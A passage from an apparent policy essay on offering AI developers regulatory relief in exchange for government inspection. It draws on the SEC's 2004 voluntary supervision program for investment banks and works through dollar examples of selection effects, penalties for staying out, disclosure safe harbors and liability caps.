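The closest precedent is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program in which large companies voluntarily accepted supervision in return for easier rules. In 2004 the SEC let big securities firms use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold, if their parent companies agreed to supervision. The SEC expected the change to cut the deductions in that calculation by about 40% on average. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, the five largest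 independent investment banks, all joined. They also joined because European rules would otherwise have subjected them to supervision in Europe.

By late September 2008 JPMorgan Chase had bought the failing Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's inspector general reported that the commission's staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the firm limit these risks. Bear Stearns was meeting the program's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the program on September 26, saying the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

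The role of the easier capital rules in the collapse is disputed. The Government Accountability Office later noted that several of the banks had been about as heavily indebted in 1998, years before the program began. The evidence is clearer that officials had the access they had bargained for, saw the problem, and did not act on it. Cox blamed the banks' freedom to leave the program, which weakened the supervisors' authority. Their main sanction was to withdraw the capital relief, which could have brought down a bank already in trouble.

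### Who would accept the offer

Any voluntary bargain has a selection problem, because the companies that most need inspection have the most to lose from it. A developer has reason to join if the relief is worth more than the cost of access plus the expected cost of what inspectors find, including fines, lawsuits, delays and lost customers.

If relief is worth $400 million and access costs $50 million in staff time and security, a developer gains by joining only if it expects access to cause less than $350 million in other losses. A developer that expects $150 million in such losses would gain $200 million, while one that expects $600 million would lose $250 million and so stays out.

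The resulting reports would mislead the public even if every inspector did excellent work. If developers' expected trouble is spread evenly between zero and $700 million, the half with the least expected trouble join. They average $175 million, compared with $350 million for the whole industry, and inspectors never visit the companies that account for three-quarters of the total.

Attracting the worse developer with a more generous offer would be expensive. The relief would have to exceed $650 million, while the better developer would join for anything over $200 million. If the law offered both the same terms, the better developer would receive over $450 million more than it needed to join.

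Penalizing developers that stay out works better. With relief still at $400 million, any penalty above $250 million for refusing would bring in the worse developer. The penalty could be a levy, exclusion from government contracts or a higher insurance requirement. Publishing the list of participants would add pressure, because customers and investors would ask why a company was missing. Banks in the SEC's program faced a similar pressure from the threat of European supervision, and all five joined. A legal duty to accept inspection would go furthest, by removing the option to stay out. If Congress can pass such a duty, it does not have to offer each company relief in exchange for access, although it may still have to make concessions to win votes.

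Protection for honest disclosure would lower *T* directly. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. If a similar rule halved the worse developer's expected trouble to $300 million, joining would cost it a total of $350 million, so it would accept the $400 million. The rule should waive fines for promptly reported problems that the company fixes, but victims should still be able to sue.

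A company can also join in good faith and leave when inspectors find something. Suppose the $400 million of relief and the $50 million of access costs are spread evenly over four years. After a year, inspectors find a problem that would cost the company $350 million if it stayed. The remaining three years of relief are worth $262.5 million after access costs, so the company does better by leaving. If leaving meant repaying the first year's $100 million of relief, staying would be cheaper by $12.5 million. The law should also let inspectors finish an open investigation after a company withdraws.

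The selection effect would be weaker if developers did not know their own problems. OpenAI's managers did not understand the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. A developer unaware of its problems might join expecting little trouble, and inspectors would then find more than it expected. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a developer considering the offer would have a reason to look for its problems first.

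### When relief makes a developer less careful

Forms of relief differ in how much they weaken the reasons for caution, and in whether officials can take them back.

| Relief | Effect on caution | Can officials withdraw it from one company? |
|---|---|---|
| One federal report in place of several state reports | Little, if the federal duty is as strict | No |
| A ban on new state safety laws | Removes the threat of stricter rules | No |
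| Capped or barred lawsuits | Weakens it, unless the company must prove its safeguards work | Yes |
| Looser safety rules | Reduces protection directly | Yes, but perhaps not in a crisis |
| Electricity and faster permits | None directly, but development speeds up | Mostly before construction |
| Help against spies | Improves protection against theft | In theory |

The government gives up the least by offering to remove duplicate paperwork. A developer saves money by filing one thorough report instead of three similar ones, and the public loses nothing if state officials can read that report.

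Liability protection can cost the public much more than regulatory relief because it weakens a developer's financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents an average of $100 million of damage a year, so a developer liable for all of the damage has a financial reason to buy it. If a law caps liability at $5 billion, the safeguard saves the developer only $25 million a year, less than it costs. If the developer then goes without the safeguard, the government has gained an inspector, but the annual chance of an accident stays at 1%.

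Making the cap depend on the safeguard reverses this. A developer that buys the safeguard pays $40 million a year plus an average of $25 million in capped liability, or $65 million. One that does not buy it has a 1% risk of owing the full $20 billion, an average of $200 million. Inspection then becomes useful because the inspector can confirm that the safeguard is in place and working. For AI, this depends on whether someone can tell a working safeguard from one that only looks good on paper. Even then, victims of an accident would bear up to $15 billion of the loss.

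A liability cap does less harm when the developer could not pay the full damages anyway. A company worth $5 billion that causes a $20 billion accident goes bankrupt, so it already has little financial reason to prevent the last $15 billion of damage. For such a company, a cap combined with compulsory insurance, as at nuclear plants, could leave victims better off than unlimited liability. The largest developers could pay far more, so the same cap would mostly spare them damages they could pay.
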